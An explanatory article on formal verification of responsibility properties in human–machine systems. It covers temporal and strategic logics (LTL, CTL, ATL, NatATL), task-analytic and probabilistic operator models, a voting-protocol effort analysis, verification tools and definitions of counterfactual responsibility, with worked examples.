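# Formal verification of responsibility properties in systems of humans and AI agents

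## What does it mean to verify that a system of people and machines behaves responsibly?

Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a system has a stated property. An engineer models the situations the system can be in and how it can move between them, and writes the property in a logical language with an exact meaning. A proof or an exhaustive computation then establishes whether the property holds in every case the model covers. Engineers first used the method on circuits, communication protocols and software. Researchers have since applied it to systems in which people and machines act together, and to properties of responsibility: whether a supervisor can still prevent a harm, who could have prevented one that happened, and who must answer for it.

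Ferrando and Malvone's tutorial on checking systems with several decision-makers, *Don't Trust Your Agents, Verify Them*, discusses the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber car struck a pedestrian. It describes how the car's perception software repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian while emergency braking was off and the design relied on a human to step in. They attribute the failure to how authority was split between the person and the automation. Checking either one alone would probably have missed this problem.

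### A supervisor and a machine

This problem arises even in a very small system. A machine can act or hold, and a supervisor can stop the machine or allow it to go on. They choose at the same moment, and harm follows only if the machine acts and the supervisor allows it.

A model of this system needs three states (possible situations): start, safe and harm. A transition is a passage from one state to the next. What determines the transition out of the start state is the joint action, meaning the pair of choices taken together:

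| Machine | Supervisor | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| act | allow | harm |
| act | stop | safe |
| hold | allow | safe |
| hold | stop | safe |

After that one step nothing changes. The safe state leads only to itself, and so does the harm state. (The loops are there because most of these logics describe runs that go on forever.)

Researchers call a model of this kind a concurrent game structure: every agent picks an action at each step, and the joint choice determines the next state. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, define it as a list of seven items, and the example fills them in easily:

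- the agents: the machine and the supervisor
- the atoms, or basic facts that can be true or false: here just "harm"
- the states, of which there are three
- the initial state: start
- the actions open to each agent: act or hold, stop or allow
- the transition function, which is the table above plus the two loops
- the labelling, which lists the atoms true in each state: "harm" is true in the harm state and nowhere else

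An older and simpler kind of model, the Kripke structure, contains only states, their labels and the transitions between states. It doesn't record whose choice led to which state. That is usually fine for a circuit, but questions about responsibility depend on this information.

### Model checking and counterexamples

Model checking automatically and exhaustively tests whether a model satisfies a logical formula. *Model Checking*, the text of the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), defines the problem as deciding whether a formula is true at a given state of a finite structure. If the formula is false, most model checkers also return a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the formula. Clarke reports that some people use model checking just for these counterexamples, since they show an engineer where to look.

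The formulas come from temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens next, always or eventually. In linear-time temporal logic (LTL), the main operators are X (next), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until), and a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. "Harm never happens" is written G ¬harm, where ¬ means "not". The example has exactly two runs from the start state. One moves to safe and stays there, and the other moves to harm and stays there. The formula fails on the second run, so the checker returns that run. The table shows that the joint action leading to harm is act with allow.

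Computation tree logic (CTL) adds two prefixes, A for "on every future" and E for "on some future". EF harm means that harm is possible, and it is true at the start. A more typical requirement is AG(request → AF answer), which means that whenever a request occurs in any run, an answer eventually follows on every possible future. Clarke and his co-authors use the same pattern for a program waiting its turn to enter a critical section of code. In a supervised system, the request might be the machine's call for a decision and the answer the supervisor's reply. A counterexample would be a run in which a request goes out and the supervisor never replies. The requirement is weak, though, because "eventually" has no deadline, so an answer that arrives an hour late still satisfies it.

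### Who has the power to prevent harm?

If somebody cuts the wire behind the stop button, harm follows whenever the machine acts, whatever the supervisor does. Any sensible check of the design should detect that the supervisor has lost all control.

LTL and CTL can't distinguish the system with the wire cut from the system with the wire intact. In both versions, the start state has one arrow to safe and one to harm, so every LTL or CTL formula about harm has the same truth value in both. *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time* (van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2003) identifies this as a general limitation of logics like CTL, which can express that something is inevitable or possible but have no notion of agency.

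Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is the standard repair. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, replace "on some future" and "on every future" with a prefix that names a group of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if the agents in group A have strategies that make ψ come about whatever everybody else does. A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation it may meet. So "the supervisor alone can prevent harm" becomes

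⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩ G ¬harm.

To evaluate it, begin with a single step. The supervisor can ensure that the next state is free of harm if there is at least one action of the supervisor's for which every action of the machine leads to a harmless state. The table settles it:

- If the supervisor chooses allow, the machine can act, and the next state is harm. This choice gives no guarantee.
- If the supervisor chooses stop, the next state is safe when the machine acts and safe when it holds. This choice works.

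One working choice is enough, so the one-step claim is true. The supervisor must commit to a choice first, and the machine can then respond in the worst possible way.

Alur and colleagues' algorithm checks "always" by repeating the one-step test. It begins with the set of harmless states, start and safe, and removes any state from which the supervisor cannot force the next state to remain in the set. Start stays because of the stop button, and safe stays because it leads only to itself. The algorithm ends because no state was removed, and the formula is true at start because start is in the final set. With the wire cut, both of the supervisor's choices can end in harm, so the first round removes start and the formula is false there, which means ATL can distinguish the two designs.

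The ATL formula ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩ G ¬harm is a claim about ability. It is true in the same model in which the CTL formula AG ¬harm is false, because the supervisor can prevent harm but may not do so. A designer has to prove the ATL formula to show that a person keeps control, and the CTL formula to show that the system is safe.

An outcome can also be possible even though an agent cannot ensure it. In Ferrando and Malvone's tutorial, car A wants to overtake car B. It succeeds only if A pulls out and B does not accelerate. The CTL formula "A possibly gets past" is true, but the ATL formula "A can ensure getting past" is false, because B can always speed up. Alur and colleagues describe this as the difference between collaborative and adversarial possibility.

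ATL can also express the limits of an agent's power. One of their examples is a railway crossing where a train requests entry and a controller grants, denies or delays the request. The controller can keep the train out whenever it is outside without a grant, but can never force a train that is outside to enter. Similarly, the supervisor and the machine can each prevent harm alone, the machine by holding and the supervisor by stopping, but they can cause it only together.

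### Knowledge and chance

So far, we have assumed the supervisor sees everything. A real supervisor looks at a screen, where different situations can look the same. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge therefore add a knowledge operator to ATL. The formula K_a φ, "agent a knows that φ", is true in a state if φ is true in every state that agent a cannot tell apart from it.

Imagine a second possible starting situation, identical on the supervisor's screen, in which the machine is halfway through an evasive manoeuvre. Here harm follows exactly if the supervisor presses stop. Now take the formula

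K_supervisor ⟨⟨supervisor⟩⟩ X ¬harm,

or in words, "the supervisor knows that there is some way to prevent harm at the next step". It is true. In one situation stop works, in the other allow works, and so in both there is something that works. But the supervisor has no idea which.

*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this point with the difference between knowing that some password opens a safe and knowing the password. The supervisor lacks a uniform strategy, which is one that picks the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. If the verifier counts only uniform strategies, "the supervisor can prevent harm" changes from true to false, even though the machinery is the same. This seems right for most questions about responsibility, because it would be odd to hold a person responsible for a choice between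 two buttons when they had no information about which to press.

Chance requires another kind of model, such as a Markov decision process, in which some choices are free and their results follow known probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine can either act or hold, and that the supervisor misses one alarm in twenty, in which case the machine's action goes through by default. *Property Specification*, part of the manual for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, gives the sample formula P<0.01 [ F "error" ], which means that under every strategy, the probability of ever reaching an error state is below 0.01. With "harm" in place of "error", the formula is false in this example, because the probability of harm is 0 if the machine always holds but 0.05 if it acts. PRISM can also compute the worst-case probability directly.

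The checker takes the one-in-twenty figure as given, so its result is only as reliable as whatever study of real supervisors supports that figure.

### Rules of conduct, responsibility for outcomes, and accountability

"Responsibility property" is a loose term. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) points out that writers on AI use responsibility, accountability and blameworthiness with various meanings, and it separates the question of how to use AI responsibly from the question of who is responsible for a particular outcome. For verification, it helps to distinguish three things, because they call for different formulas and a system can satisfy one and fail another.

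A rule of conduct is a requirement on what the agents do, and engineers check it before the system goes into use. An example is "Whenever the machine has requested a decision, it does not act until the supervisor has answered." This rule can be written in ordinary temporal logic, so any LTL or CTL checker can handle it. The rule applies whether or not anyone comes to harm, so a machine can break it harmlessly, or follow it and still do damage if the supervisor gives the wrong answer.

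Responsibility for an outcome concerns which agents had power over it. For the supervisor, we can check the sentence "Harm has occurred, and one step earlier the supervisor had an action that would have prevented it whatever the machine did." *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) uses essentially this test for one-shot games, though other definitions add conditions, such as what the agents knew. In the original example, once harm occurs, the sentence is true of the supervisor, and the matching sentence is true of the machine, which could have held. If the wire is cut, only the sentence about the machine is true.

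Accountability means being the party that must answer for a failure, on evidence that others can examine. This introduces an examiner who took no part in events and sees only the records. The sentence to check is "Whenever harm has occurred, the examiner knows whether the supervisor pressed stop." It is a knowledge formula, with the examiner as an extra agent who has no moves. In the original design, the formula holds even without a log, because only one joint action leads to harm and the examiner can infer both choices from the harm. If the wire is cut, the formula fails, because harm now follows from both act with allow and act with stop, and an examiner who sees only the damage can't tell which it was. Adding a log of button presses makes the formula hold again.

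Suppose a supervisor sees the alarm, presses a button that doesn't work, and watches the harm happen. The supervisor followed the rules and could not have prevented the harm, but would need the log to prove either fact.

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, by Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, points out that a designer has to specify which agents are responsible for bringing something about, and that a verifier may later want to determine which agents were responsible for what happened.

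### Where the field came from

The oldest source of this work is program verification. From the 1960s on, computer scientists proved programs correct by hand. According to Emerson's Turing lecture, this was tedious, and even a short program could need a long proof. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for programs meant to keep running, such as operating systems. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, Queille and Sifakis in France replaced the handmade proof with an automatic search. Many colleagues doubted that this could work in practice, because the number of states to search multiplies with every component added, but chip makers and software companies came to use it routinely.

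Logics of strategic ability followed in the late 1990s, when Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman first presented ATL. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge operators a few years later, and research groups built tools for these logics. In *VITAMIN*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) single out two of these tools, MCMAS and STV, as pillars of the field, but complain that both are hard to extend and hard to use without a strong background in formal methods.

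Dastani and Yazdanpanah start from an account of responsibility by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, which sets three conditions. The agent must be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong; the agent's action must be causally related to the outcome; and the agent must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Logicians have had the most success with the third condition, which translates almost directly into the existence of a strategy. Intentions and norms are harder to formalize, and Dastani and Yazdanpanah list both as needing further work.

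The last field this work draws on is human factors engineering, the study of how people operate equipment and where they go wrong. A logician models the supervisor as free to choose between "stop" and "allow", but an actual supervisor has to notice the alarm, work out what it means and reach the button in time, perhaps at the end of a long shift. Human factors engineers have methods for breaking such a job into steps and cataloguing the slips that happen at each one. A model needs some of this detail to represent a human supervisor realistically.

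## How is a person represented in a model that software can check?

The supervisor in the three-state example is modelled only as someone with two buttons. They have no procedure to follow, never get tired, and can carry out a plan of any complexity. This model is right for some questions. Other models add a procedure, a success rate, or a limit on the complexity of the plans the person can follow. The choice matters because the same formula about the same machine can be true with one model of the person and false with another.

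### A person who may do anything the interface permits

The simplest approach is to model only the interface and let the person use any controls in any order. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, give the example of a light with two switches, which is on when exactly one of them is up. The model has four states, one for each combination of switch positions, and in every state the person may flip either switch.

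The CTL formula `AG EF on` is true in this model. It means that whatever the person has done so far, some sequence of flips will turn the light on. The formula `AG(on → AG on)`, or "once the light is on, it stays on", is false, and the counterexample is a run in which the person flips the same switch twice. The formula fails because the modelled person has no reason to leave the switch alone, not because of a fault in the wiring.

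Campos and Harrison, whose work the review describes, sorted the useful properties of interfaces into four types. Reachability properties concern whether the interface can get to a given state, and visibility properties require that an action eventually produces visible feedback. Task-related properties require that the interface lets the person achieve some goal, and reliability properties cover other features that support safe use. Campos and Harrison checked a medical syringe pump, which delivers a drug according to a prescription the operator types in. They wrote formulas to show how to get from each of the interface's 54 states to each of the others, a total of 2,862 ordered pairs, which is too many to try by hand. A model checker can also find the route. If an analyst asserts that one state is unreachable from another and the assertion is false, the counterexample is a sequence of button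 presses that gets there. Researchers have run similar checks on the air conditioning panel of a Toyota Corolla, a pump for patient-controlled pain relief and the cockpit interface to an autopilot.

Modeling a person as unrestricted, able to press any buttons in any order, gives the strongest guarantee of safety. If no sequence of button presses leads to harm, the machine is safe whether the operator is trained, exhausted or malicious, because any operator can only press some sequence of buttons. Designers should usually prefer this guarantee when they can get it.

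A proof that harm never occurs is rarely available when the design relies on a person to prevent it. In the three-state example, the counterexample to AG ¬harm is a supervisor who lets a harmful action through. The ATL formula for the supervisor's power to prevent harm is true there, but it requires only that some strategy for preventing harm exist, however hard it would be to carry out. Neither check establishes what happens when a competent person does the job as the manual describes.

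### A person who follows a procedure

Human factors engineers already use task models to describe how operators are supposed to do their jobs. A task model is usually a tree that breaks a goal into activities, and these into single actions such as pressing a key. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presents a language for such trees, the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), and a program that translates them into input for a model checker.

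An EOFM treats the person as something with inputs and outputs. The inputs come from the displays, the surroundings, the goals of the mission and other people. The outputs are actions on the controls. Private variables can stand for what the person has noticed or remembers. Each activity can have up to three conditions:

- a precondition, which must be true before the activity can start
- a repeat condition, which must be true for the person to do it again
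- a completion condition, which must be true when it ends

Each activity also has one of nine operators, which determines how its parts are carried out. Six operators specify how many parts are carried out (any number, at least one, or all) and whether they must run one at a time or may run in parallel. The other three require exactly one part, all parts in the listed order, or all parts at the same moment.

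While the model runs, every activity and action is in one of three conditions: Ready, Executing or Done. Consider a supervisor whose only activity is to handle alarms. The precondition is that the alarm is sounding, the repeat condition is the same, and the completion condition is that the alarm is silent. The activity has two parts in a fixed order, "read the screen" and "press stop". It runs as follows:

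1. The alarm sounds, so the precondition is true and the activity moves from Ready to Executing.
2. "Read the screen" comes first in the order, so it can start as soon as its parent activity is Executing. It then moves to Done.
3. "Press stop" can start only now, because the part before it is Done.
4. After the press, if the alarm is silent, the activity moves to Done and later resets to Ready for the next alarm. If the alarm is still sounding, both parts go back to Ready and the supervisor begins again.

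If somebody has cut the wire behind the stop button, this supervisor keeps reading and pressing the button, and the harm still happens. The run is a counterexample in which the person followed the procedure fully. This helps in deciding who or what is responsible, because the failure must then lie in the machine, the procedure or the way they fit together.

Bolton and colleagues' program turns the tree into code for the Symbolic Analysis Laboratory (SAL), a set of verification tools. Each activity and action becomes a variable with the values Ready, Executing and Done, and the rules for moving between these values become transitions. Each human action also becomes a true-or-false signal to the interface. The person acts only when the interface is ready for input, and an action counts as Done only after the interface has received it. The analyst joins this model of the person to models of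 the interface, the automation, the surroundings and the mission, and the checker searches every combination. If the procedure allows steps in more than one order, the search covers every permitted order.

The main example is a driver with a simple cruise control. The car approaches a traffic light through seven distance intervals, and in one of them another car may merge from a ramp. The driver can drive at three speeds and has three tasks: to keep the desired speed, avoid merging traffic and respond to the light. The property to verify is that the driver never runs a red light.

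The car's rules can mislead the driver. When the driver lifts their foot from the accelerator, the car normally slows by two speeds per interval until it stops. With the cruise control on at an intermediate speed, it slows only to the cruise speed and keeps going. The modelled driver has no indicator lamp and can tell that the cruise control is on only when the car fails to slow down. Bolton and Bass include this car in *Model Checking Human-automation Interaction with Enhanced Operator Function Model* among the systems in which they used the method to find problems and explore design changes.

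A successful check with a task model guarantees that the system is safe as long as the person follows the procedure. This is weaker than a guarantee that holds whatever the person does, but a designer can obtain it even when safety depends on the person doing something right.

### Skipped, repeated and misordered steps

People don't follow procedures perfectly, so the modelled person should be able to make mistakes. An analyst who adds mistakes by hand will check only for the ones they thought of. Bolton and Bass describe two ways to generate mistakes automatically.

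One method replaces each action in the task model with a small structure that permits either the correct act or one of the basic outward forms of error in Erik Hollnagel's catalogue, such as skipping an act or repeating it. If the procedure is A, B, C, a person making one error might skip B (A, C) or repeat it (A, B, B, C). More complicated mistakes combine basic ones. For example, doing B, A, C counts as two errors, an extra B at the start and a skipped B after A.

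The other way is to loosen the rules that govern Ready, Executing and Done for whole activities, so that the person can omit an activity, repeat it or carry it out when the situation does not call for it. This represents what the psychologist James Reason called slips, or failures of attention. The two ways can produce different error counts. If checking a dose takes three key presses, a person who forgets the whole check has made three errors at the level of actions but only one slip.

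Both techniques cap the number of errors in a run, so the errors must be counted. Without a cap, the person in the model could do almost anything. An analyst can start with a cap of zero and raise it until a counterexample appears, which gives a rough idea of how many mistakes it takes for normal work to end in an accident.

Bolton and Bass applied the action-level technique to a radiation therapy machine. One such machine, the Therac-25, killed patients, and Bolton and colleagues' review lists it among the failures in which the interaction between people and automation played a role.

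An invented machine shows how the search works. Suppose it has a weak beam and a strong beam, and the strong beam is safe only with a metal plate in front of it. The plate moves at once when the operator selects a beam, but the beam takes several seconds to change strength. Every treatment starts on the weak setting. The property is that the machine never fires the strong beam without the plate:

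G ¬(strong ∧ fired ∧ ¬plate).

With a cap of zero mistakes, the operator always selects the right beam and the property holds. With a cap of one, the checker can return a run in which the operator wants the weak beam but selects the strong one, so the plate moves in and the beam powers up. The operator notices, corrects the selection and fires when the plate has already moved away but the beam is still strong. So a single mistake is enough to violate the property, even if the operator has corrected it. The designer could add a lock that prevents firing until the beam has settled, and run the check again.

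Bolton and Bass have also applied the method to a pain relief pump and to the checklist for an aircraft's instrument landing. They note that analyses with generated errors scale badly, because each possible error multiplies the number of runs to search, and that nearly all of this work covers only one operator at a time.

The checker's logic also treats an error as either possible or impossible. The checker therefore cannot distinguish a mistake that operators make every week from one they make once in a career unless the model includes probabilities.

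### A person with measured tendencies

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models an operator who works with a surveillance drone. The drone flies along a network of roads between six places of interest, called waypoints, and does most of the piloting itself. The operator points the camera, judges whether each image is good enough, and makes the drone circle and try again if it is not. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses which road the drone takes next. Some areas are restricted because flying there is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

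The model is a Markov decision process. The drone's choices are free, and everything about the operator is a matter of chance:

- Workload is low or high with equal probability.
- Accuracy is the probability of getting a good image. It has one value for low workload and a smaller one for high workload.
- Fatigue sets in after a certain number of images. From then on, the model multiplies the accuracy by a discount factor.
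- Route choices follow fixed probabilities, for example 0.5 for one particular road at a junction.

These numbers are meant to come from training logs or experiments. The ones in the study are invented but follow trends in human factors research. For example, Feng and colleagues cite a study of people watching for rare signals, whose response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and eventually levelled off at 70–80% of their starting level.

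A small calculation shows what such a model can tell a designer. Say the accuracy is 0.9 at low workload and 0.7 at high workload. The two are equally likely, so the chance that an image is good is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8.

Each retry takes 10 time units. Let p be the chance of a good image and W the expected waiting time at a waypoint. With probability 1 − p the image is bad, and the drone then spends 10 units on another attempt and is back where it started. So W = (1 − p)(10 + W), which gives

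W = 10(1 − p)/p.

For p = 0.8, the expected wait is 2.5 time units. If the operator is tired, with a fatigue factor of 0.8, the chance of a good image falls by a fifth to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the expected wait more than doubles to 10 × 0.36/0.64, or about 5.6 units.

The result depends on how often the model redraws the operator's workload. The code that accompanies PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* draws it afresh for every retry, so averaging the accuracies first is correct. If a busy operator instead stayed busy until the image was good, the expected wait for the rested operator would be about 1.1 units at low workload and 4.3 at high workload, or 2.7 on average, a small difference in this case.

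PRISM does the same kind of calculation for the whole mission, and at the same time finds the best route for the drone. The query

R{"time"}min=? [ F w1&w2&w6 ]

asks for the smallest expected time until the drone has visited waypoints 1, 2 and 6. As one would expect, Feng and colleagues find that missions take longer with operators who are less accurate or tire sooner. Accuracy seems to matter more than fatigue. The calculation above suggests why: fatigue costs about 3 extra units at a waypoint, while a single leg of the flight takes 60.

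The operator's habits in choosing roads have a larger effect and change the drone's best plan. If the operator always avoids the restricted zones, the plan that uses the least fuel visits waypoint 6 first, returns to the start and then flies to waypoint 2, using 8 units. If the operator tends to choose the risky roads, the best plan uses only 5 units but goes through a restricted zone. Time and risk trade off in a similar way. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the drone can finish in about 400 time units if 0.75 zone visits on average are acceptable, but it needs at least 1,040 to avoid the zones altogether.

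Modeling the operator's behavior as random is a good way to predict how a mission is likely to go, but it is a poor basis for questions about responsibility. If the operator picks the risky road and the drone enters a restricted zone as a result, the model represents the operator's decision only as a random event with a certain probability. Only the drone has choices, and therefore strategies, so it is meaningless to ask whether the operator could have prevented the entry. To answer that question, the model has to give the operator choices again.

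### An operator whose choices have no assumed probabilities

Feng and colleagues also built a second version of the model because reliable probabilities for an operator's route choices are hard to get, and an operator may redirect the drone for unforeseen reasons. In this version, the operator's image quality is still a matter of chance, but the road and the angle at which the drone approaches a waypoint are free choices, without assigned probabilities.

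The model is now a stochastic game, meaning a model with two sides that choose freely and some events left to chance. The query becomes

⟨⟨p1⟩⟩ R{"time"}min=? [ Fc w1&w2&w6 ],

where p1 is the drone. The prefix has the same role as in ATL: it asks for the best result that the drone can guarantee whatever the operator does. (One line of the published code for the game contains an error about tired operators.) An analyst could put the operator in the prefix instead and ask what the operator can guarantee.

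If the model gives the operator complete freedom, the drone cannot guarantee that it will complete a mission such as visiting all six waypoints, because the operator could send it around the same three forever. No real operator would do this, but the game covers the worst case. Feng and colleagues therefore add a single parameter, the probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. An analyst could measure it by counting how often operators delegate in training, and unlike the probability of choosing a particular road, it does not depend on the map.

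The more the operator delegates, the faster the drone can be guaranteed to finish. For the mission with three waypoints, Feng and colleagues put the expected time at around 3,500 units if the operator delegates nothing, compared with about 400 possible with fixed route probabilities. The gap comes from assuming nothing about the operator's route choices, and doesn't mean that real operators would be so slow.

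There is a useful middle ground between the two versions. Suppose an operator at a junction can choose road X, Y or Z. Each possible habit is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, and together these habits form a triangle with "always X", "always Y" and "always Z" at its corners. The first version of the model picks a single point in the triangle, and the game allows every point. Feng and colleagues suggest using a smaller triangle inside it that covers the habits operators might plausibly have. The drone's plan then works for any operator whose habits fall within the smaller triangle. If the guaranteed result is still too poor, the analyst finds the corner of the smaller triangle that produces it and studies whether real operators behave that way, so that researchers collect data on the behavior that affects the proof.

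### A person who can follow only simple plans

The operator in the game is free to choose, but can also follow a strategy of any complexity. A strategy in ATL may assign a separate action to each state, and a realistic model can have millions of states. "The supervisor can prevent harm" may therefore be true only because of a strategy too long for any supervisor to learn, and it would be unfair to hold a supervisor responsible for not using it.

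In *Natural strategic ability*, Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano define what makes a strategy simple and consider only simple strategies. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The person performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is ⊤, which is always true, so at least one rule always applies.

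The complexity of a natural strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. Suppose the supervisor should stop the machine when there is an alarm, unless the alarm is only a test, and should otherwise let it work. This strategy has two rules:

1. alarm ∧ ¬test → stop
2. ⊤ → allow

The first condition has four symbols (alarm, ∧, ¬ and test) and the second has one. The complexity is 5.

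A longer list can be simpler by this measure. The following three rules lead to exactly the same behaviour:

1. test → allow
2. alarm → stop
3. ⊤ → allow

Each condition has one symbol, so the complexity is 3. The order of the rules makes "and" and "not" unnecessary. No strategy with a complexity of 2 would work, because it could have only one condition of one symbol before the final ⊤. A supervisor who watched only for alarms would stop the machine during tests, and one who watched only for tests could not tell an emergency from normal work.

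The logic NatATL puts this limit into the ATL operator. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k ψ

is true if the agents in group A have natural strategies with a total complexity of at most k that make ψ come about whatever everybody else does. In the example, the claim that the supervisor can stop the machine exactly when necessary is false for k = 2 and true for k = 3. So the answer to "can the supervisor do it?" is now a number as well as a yes or no, and a designer can compare two interfaces by asking which one makes do with a smaller k.

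A low k is a good result only if ψ includes everything the person is supposed to achieve. In the original three-state example, the supervisor can prevent harm with the single rule "⊤ → stop", which has a complexity of 1. This rule is easy to remember, but it makes the machine useless.

Natural strategies also suit people who see only part of the situation. If the conditions mention only facts that the supervisor can observe, the strategy is automatically uniform. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019), in *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information*, extend the theory to such agents and show that verifying them is usually no harder than verifying agents who see everything. They note that this is unlike most results about strategic logics.

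### How hard is it to check one's own vote?

Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, applied the idea to vVote, an electronic system that some voters used in the 2014 election in the Australian state of Victoria. vVote lets voters check that the election authority has recorded their vote correctly. One part of the ballot lists the candidates in random order, and the other has boxes to mark and a code for that order. The voter destroys the list and keeps a copy of the other part as a receipt. The receipt does not reveal the vote, because nobody else can tell which candidate belonged to which box. After the election, the voter can compare the receipt with a public bulletin board.

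The protection works only if enough people make the comparison, and people tend to skip what is tedious. Jamroga and colleagues therefore propose to grade security by the effort it demands from the voter. They wrote four strategies for the voter and computed the complexity of each:

| What the voter does | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Votes and makes the final check, treated as one action | 15 |
| Also makes two optional checks along the way | 21 |
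| Votes and makes the final check in two parts, serial number and preferences | 17 |
| Makes both comparisons symbol by symbol | 29 |

Three of these rows describe nearly the same behaviour at different levels of detail, and their complexities range from 15 to 29. Jamroga and colleagues stress that the level of detail has to be right. An analyst should compare complexities only between models with the same level of detail.

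A task's complexity also differs from the time it takes. The symbol-by-symbol check takes the voter 9 + (2n + 1) + (2m + 1) steps, where n is the length of the serial number and m is the number of preferences to compare. With a serial number of 10 symbols and 8 preferences, that is 47 steps. Doubling the length of the serial number would add 20 steps, but the complexity would stay at 29 because the voter would follow the same rules more often. A voter may well find this repetition tedious but not difficult, and complexity measures only difficulty.

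Jamroga and colleagues did the analysis mainly by hand. To confirm the voter's four strategies, they built each one into the model, so that the voter could do nothing else, and used the model checker UPPAAL to test whether every remaining run reached the goal. UPPAAL confirmed all four within seconds. These checks show that the strategies work, but not that they are the simplest available. The strategy of complexity 15 can be simplified. One of its rules has the condition "the second check succeeded, or it failed, or the voter has left the polling station", which counts as five symbols. Three separate rules with the same action would count as three in total. Splitting this condition and the voter's other "or" in this way reduces the complexity from 15 to 12 without changing the behaviour. The published figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the complexity required.

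The same method can measure an attacker's effort. Jamroga and colleagues describe three strategies for controlling another person's vote. Demanding proof of the vote and punishing disobedience has a complexity of 16, infecting a voting machine to spy on the voter has a complexity of 7, and infecting the machine to replace the vote has a complexity of 6. The measure counts the conditions that a person has to keep in mind, and "infect the machine" is a single action in the model, however much skill it takes. A low score therefore doesn't mean that hacking a voting machine is easier than casting a vote. The measure is more informative for an ordinary voter or a supervisor pressing buttons, because their actions are easy to carry out.

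### Tools and extensions

Until 2024 no software could check NatATL formulas. Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024), in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, built the first such tool, as part of the open-source model checker VITAMIN. It works in three steps:

1. It generates the natural strategies of the group, starting with the simplest.
2. For each one, it removes from the model all transitions that the strategy rules out.
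3. It checks the remaining model with an ordinary CTL algorithm. If the formula is true, it returns the strategy. Otherwise it goes on to the next.

The tool tries the simplest strategies first, so it also finds the smallest k that works. Because the number of strategies grows exponentially with k, Aruta and colleagues recommend limiting k to about 10 for one agent and less for several. The tool is slowest when no strategy works, because it has to try all of them. It therefore helps to check the ordinary ATL formula first, since agents with no strategy at all have no simple one either.

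The tool can also represent people who remember what has happened. The conditions in their rules are patterns in the system's history, as in "if the alarm has sounded twice since the last reset, stop". Memory makes the search slower because the tool must keep track of different histories that lead to the same state.

*NatSTV* (Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga, 2025) presents a second tool. The paper starts from the same concern as the voting study, that voters make mistakes, ignore instructions and skip procedures they find too complex or too slow.

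*Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) combines natural strategies with chance, a feature of the earlier models, to check whether a person with a simple plan can succeed with a given probability. This would suit the drone operator, who is both free to choose and fallible. However, the computation is demanding. If the strategies can include random choices, the known methods need memory that grows at least exponentially.

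Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, also limit the agent's resources and allow statements to be partly true. Each action uses part of a budget that is never refilled, and a statement such as "the drone is at a safe distance" can have a value between 0 and 1. In their case study, one drone carries an object to a rescue zone while a hostile drone pursues it. If a move to the right uses 3 units of energy and an ascent uses 2, a budget of 5 allows one of each, and a plan that needs more fails however simple it is. A person's time or attention could be modelled the same way. The paper defines a strategy's complexity as the number of symbols in it, but gives the carrier's two-rule strategy a complexity of 2, which is the number of rules. By the definition it should be 3.

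The most recent approach, described in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026), tries to avoid the exhaustive search. A language model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a natural strategy from a description of the system, and VITAMIN checks it. If the strategy fails, the language model receives an explanation and can try again. This gave the right outcome in 92% of the test cases and worked with complexity limits as high as 100, while the exhaustive tool can manage only about 10. A strategy that VITAMIN has certified is as reliable as one found by exhaustive search. But if the language model finds nothing and the ordinary ATL check shows that some strategy exists, it is still unknown whether a person could manage with a simple one.

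## When does a model count someone as responsible for an outcome?

Once a model includes both the people and the machines, a verifier can take a run that ends in harm and ask who was responsible for it. Most logicians answer with some version of the same definition, which Gladyshev and colleagues set out as three conditions. A group of agents is responsible for an outcome if

1. the outcome occurred,
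2. the group earlier had a strategy to prevent it, and
3. no smaller part of the group had such a strategy.

A group of agents, which can have just one member, is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the group could have prevented it. Researchers call this passive or counterfactual responsibility because it depends on what the agents could have done.

In the three-state example, suppose the machine acts, the supervisor allows it, and harm follows. Each could have prevented the harm alone, the supervisor by pressing stop and the machine by holding, so each is responsible. The pair is not a responsible group, because neither needed the other to prevent the harm.

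The third condition keeps irrelevant people out. Without it, the supervisor together with a cleaner in the next building would also be a responsible group. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, drop the condition because they think it doesn't fit how people talk about blame. For example, someone who blames millennials for the decline of American cheese doesn't mean that no millennial likes it. The smallest groups still seem more useful to an investigator.

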